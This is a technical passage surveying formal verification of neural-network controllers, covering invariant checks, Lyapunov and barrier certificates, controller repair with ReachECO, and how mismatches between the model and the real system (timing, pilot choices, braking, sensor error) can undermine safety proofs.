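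A violation of the envelope doesn't always lead to a crash, because an envelope may forbid some harmless actions. A simulation may therefore be needed to confirm that a listed region is dangerous. The method also requires an envelope that has already been proved safe. Such proofs exist in the control literature for cars and aircraft, but for a new machine, proving an envelope safe could be the hardest part of the work.

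### Checking an invariant in two parts

Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, start from a candidate invariant instead of a proved envelope. The difficult part is checking that no step can make the invariant false. General solvers can represent this check but are slow on large networks. Network verifiers handle the network well but usually can't represent the environment, especially if its behaviour is partly random.

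Zhou and Tripakis therefore connect the two with a "bridge" predicate. The network verifier takes a box of states and calculates the range of actions the network can choose there. The solver then checks that every state in the box, combined with every action in that range, leads to a state that satisfies the candidate invariant. If only some combinations do, the program splits the box into smaller ones and tries again. If none do, the program has proved that the candidate is not an invariant.

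The test system is an object that moves through a square. Its horizontal position updates as x′ = x + 0.1a, where a is the network's horizontal output. The candidate invariant requires x to stay between 0.25 and 0.95, with similar limits on y. For the box with x between 0.85 and 0.9, the check succeeds at the right-hand edge if a is at most 0.5. For the box with x between 0.9 and 0.95, a must be at most 0.

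| Network (two layers) | General solver alone | Two-part check | Two-part check with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 units each | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 56 units each | 1,204 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 128 units each | Over an hour | 2.2 seconds (not an invariant) | 1.4 seconds |
| 1,024 units each | Over an hour | 1.9 seconds | 5.2 seconds |

The noise multiplies each movement by an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1, and the networks in that column were trained separately. In these results, network size matters much less than it does for a general solver. However, the system has only two variables and very simple motion, and the method works in discrete time, so it doesn't cover what happens between readings.

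The bridge also describes the controller in disjunctive normal form, where each disjunct gives a box and a range that contains the controller's action in that box. For the largest network without noise, the bridge has 115 boxes. Fanoos gives similar information in answer to "what do you do when" questions, but the bridge's boxes are exactly as fine as the safety proof requires.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

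Control engineers have long used functions to find invariants. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state and positive at every other state. If V falls at every step, the system must approach the target, much as a ball in a bowl settles at the bottom. A barrier function h is positive in the safe region and zero on its boundary, and it must satisfy a condition that prevents the system from crossing that boundary.

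Li and colleagues show how to check both with α,β-CROWN. The verifier accepts only boxes as input regions, but the states with V below some level ρ usually form a rounded region. The solution is to check a longer condition on a surrounding box B. For every state x in B, with successor g(x), either

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B, or V(x) ≥ ρ.

Here κ is a small positive number that sets how fast V must fall. The second alternative exempts states outside the region of interest, which would otherwise often cause the check to fail.

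Suppose a controlled system moves from x to x³ at each step. It approaches zero from any start between −1 and 1 and diverges from any start beyond them. Take V(x) = x², κ = 0.19 and the box from −2 to 2. The first alternative requires x⁶ ≤ 0.81x², which is true if x² ≤ 0.9. The condition therefore holds on the whole box with ρ = 0.9. This proves that the system approaches zero from every start with |x| below about 0.949, which is 95% of the true range.

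For continuous motion, the verifier bounds V's rate of change instead. It must also check that the system can't leave the box. In practice it skips a small area around the target, so the proof shows that the system enters this area but not that it settles exactly on the target.

The barrier condition for continuous motion is that h never falls faster than αh, where α is a positive constant:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh.

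As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero. For the braking car, h = d − v²/(2a) is a natural choice. If the car accelerates at a rate u, negative when braking, the condition becomes

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

On the boundary, where h is 0, this condition requires full braking. At 10 m/s, with a = 5, α = 1 and 5 metres of margin, it requires braking at 2.5 m/s² or more. A barrier function therefore gives a requirement that tightens gradually as the margin shrinks, which may suit a smooth controller better than a fixed list of permitted actions.

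The certificate functions can be neural networks, and the same program can train them together with the controller. The learned certificates in the 2026 verification competition had at most six inputs.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train and verify a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables. Their certificate establishes contraction, which means that any two runs of the system move closer together at an exponential rate. The controller can therefore follow a planned path, because deviations from the path shrink. Training the controller and the certificate and verifying a ten-dimensional region took less than ten minutes, excluding the time to compile the program.

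Two mathematical techniques made this possible. One reduces the number of matrices to check from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The other rearranges the condition so that interval calculations give tighter bounds. In one small example, the proof requires that a quantity is never positive. The original form gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5, while the rearranged form gives −5 to 0, which is enough for the proof.

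The result doesn't guarantee that the quadrotor stays inside the verified region. Harapanahalli and colleagues point out that their definition doesn't require this. If a gust pushes the quadrotor out, the certificate no longer applies, so a safety proof needs an invariant as well.

### Maps of safe and unsafe states

These methods can also help explain a controller, because they identify regions of the state space that predicates can describe. A verified Lyapunov function marks out starting states from which the controller reaches its target. Mosaic lists the states in which a network violates its safety condition, and Teuber and colleagues suggest using this list to retrain the network or to decide when a backup controller should take over.

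A list of 49,428 regions is too long to read, but the covering procedure in Fanoos, which was built for long lists of boxes, could summarise it if each region were first enclosed in a box. An answer such as "the network may break the rule only when the other aircraft is close and slightly below" would guarantee that the network follows the rule everywhere else. A pilot or an engineer could use that guarantee more easily than a description of the network's ordinary behaviour.

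Unsafe regions can also show where to repair a controller. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way in a method called ReachECO. The method works on controllers that, unlike ordinary ReLU networks, divide the state space into a grid of cells and take one fixed action in each, so it can change the action in one cell without affecting any other.

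The method follows the reachable states forward until the planned action can no longer keep all of them from a violation. It then looks for a different action at that step. Often this is too late, as when a car is already going too fast to stop, so the method goes back one step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for two steps, then three, and so on. Several repairs may need different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one assignment that satisfies them all and stays close to the original controller. The method then repeats the reachability analysis from the earliest affected step.

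Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise control systems for a car approaching another car, which again moved at constant speed. The starting states included about 96% of those from which the approaching car could still avoid a crash.

| Method | What it knew in advance | Safety proved | Time | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | All states in which a crash is unavoidable | Yes | 2 seconds | 8% |
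| ReachECO, full braking as the only repair | Only that a crash is unsafe | Yes | 19 seconds | 13% |
| Retraining on the failures | All states in which a crash is unavoidable | Yes | 25 seconds | 97% |

All the proofs in the table hold for unlimited time. The repaired cells lie mostly along the boundary beyond which the car can't stop, even though the second version of ReachECO wasn't given that boundary at the start. The repairs also raised the controllers' average score on their original task from 2,434 to 3,861, presumably because crashes had lowered the score.

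The map of repairs shows where the original controller reacted too weakly or too late, but it can also include situations that were never dangerous. One robot controller had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but its reachability analysis failed after three steps. Changing 39 cells was enough to prove it safe. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether these cells contained rare failures that the simulations missed or only errors from the over-approximation. This hardly matters for safety, but an explanation that called the original controller dangerous in those cells might be wrong.

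On a docking task from ARCH-COMP, ReachECO repaired and certified three controllers of its own type. For the one with the most violations, it changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The search takes a lot of computation if a repair requires looking many steps ahead. All the tested systems have few variables.

### When the model differs from the machine

Every proof in this section is about equations that model a physical system. Small differences between the equations and the real system can reverse the result, and the ARCH-COMP benchmarks contain several examples.

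In the single pendulum benchmark, the network updates its action every 0.05 seconds, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the pendulum is within its safe range when required. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously. Under that assumption, a simulated run reaches the safe range too late, so the property is false. (Sasaki and colleagues name attitude control as a second such case, but their report is inconsistent: the results table lists a violation for immrax, and the text describes a proof.)

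Replacing continuous motion with discrete steps can have a similar effect. Akinwande and colleagues found that the pendulum property fails in their discrete version. The properties of two controllers that steady a cart on a spring also fail, although the ARCH-COMP tools proved both properties in continuous time.

The environment also includes people. In the ARCH-COMP version of the aircraft problem, an aircraft descends towards another about 130 feet below, and the pilot can choose among several accelerations in response to each advisory. The rule requires the aircraft to stay safe whatever the pilot chooses, but the tools simplified the problem by fixing how the pilot chooses. At a descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, the aircraft is safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration but unsafe if the pilot always picks the worst.

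The name of a benchmark can mislead, because proofs about cruise control cover different situations. The ARCH-COMP proof covers only five seconds of driving, during which the car ahead suddenly slows down. Teuber and colleagues and Kresse and colleagues prove safety for unlimited time but assume that the car ahead never changes speed, so none of these proofs covers a long drive in traffic.

Choosing cautious constants can keep a proof valid despite some differences between its model and the real system. Suppose the proof assumes that a car's brakes achieve 5 m/s², so it requires 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s. If the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the car hits an obstacle 10 metres away at about 4.5 m/s. A proof that assumed 4 m/s² would have required 12.5 metres and would still be valid for better brakes. But on ice, where braking might achieve only 1 m/s², the car would need 50 metres, and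 a controller that always kept that distance would be of little use in a city.

A proof can account for unknown forces by treating them as extra variables. Li and colleagues describe a version of the Lyapunov check in which a disturbance can take any value within a fixed limit at every step. The verifier then searches a box of states and disturbances together, which takes more computation because the box has more dimensions.

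The proof must also allow for sensor errors. If the measured distance can be wrong by 0.5 metres and the measured speed by 0.5 m/s, a car measured at 10 m/s may really be travelling at 10.5 m/s. The car is certain to have room to stop only if the measured distance is at least 10.5²/10 + 0.5, or about 11.5 metres instead of 10. The verifier must also check the network's action for every measurement that could occur in each real state. The limits on the errors have to come from tests of the sensor, because no analysis of the network can supply them.
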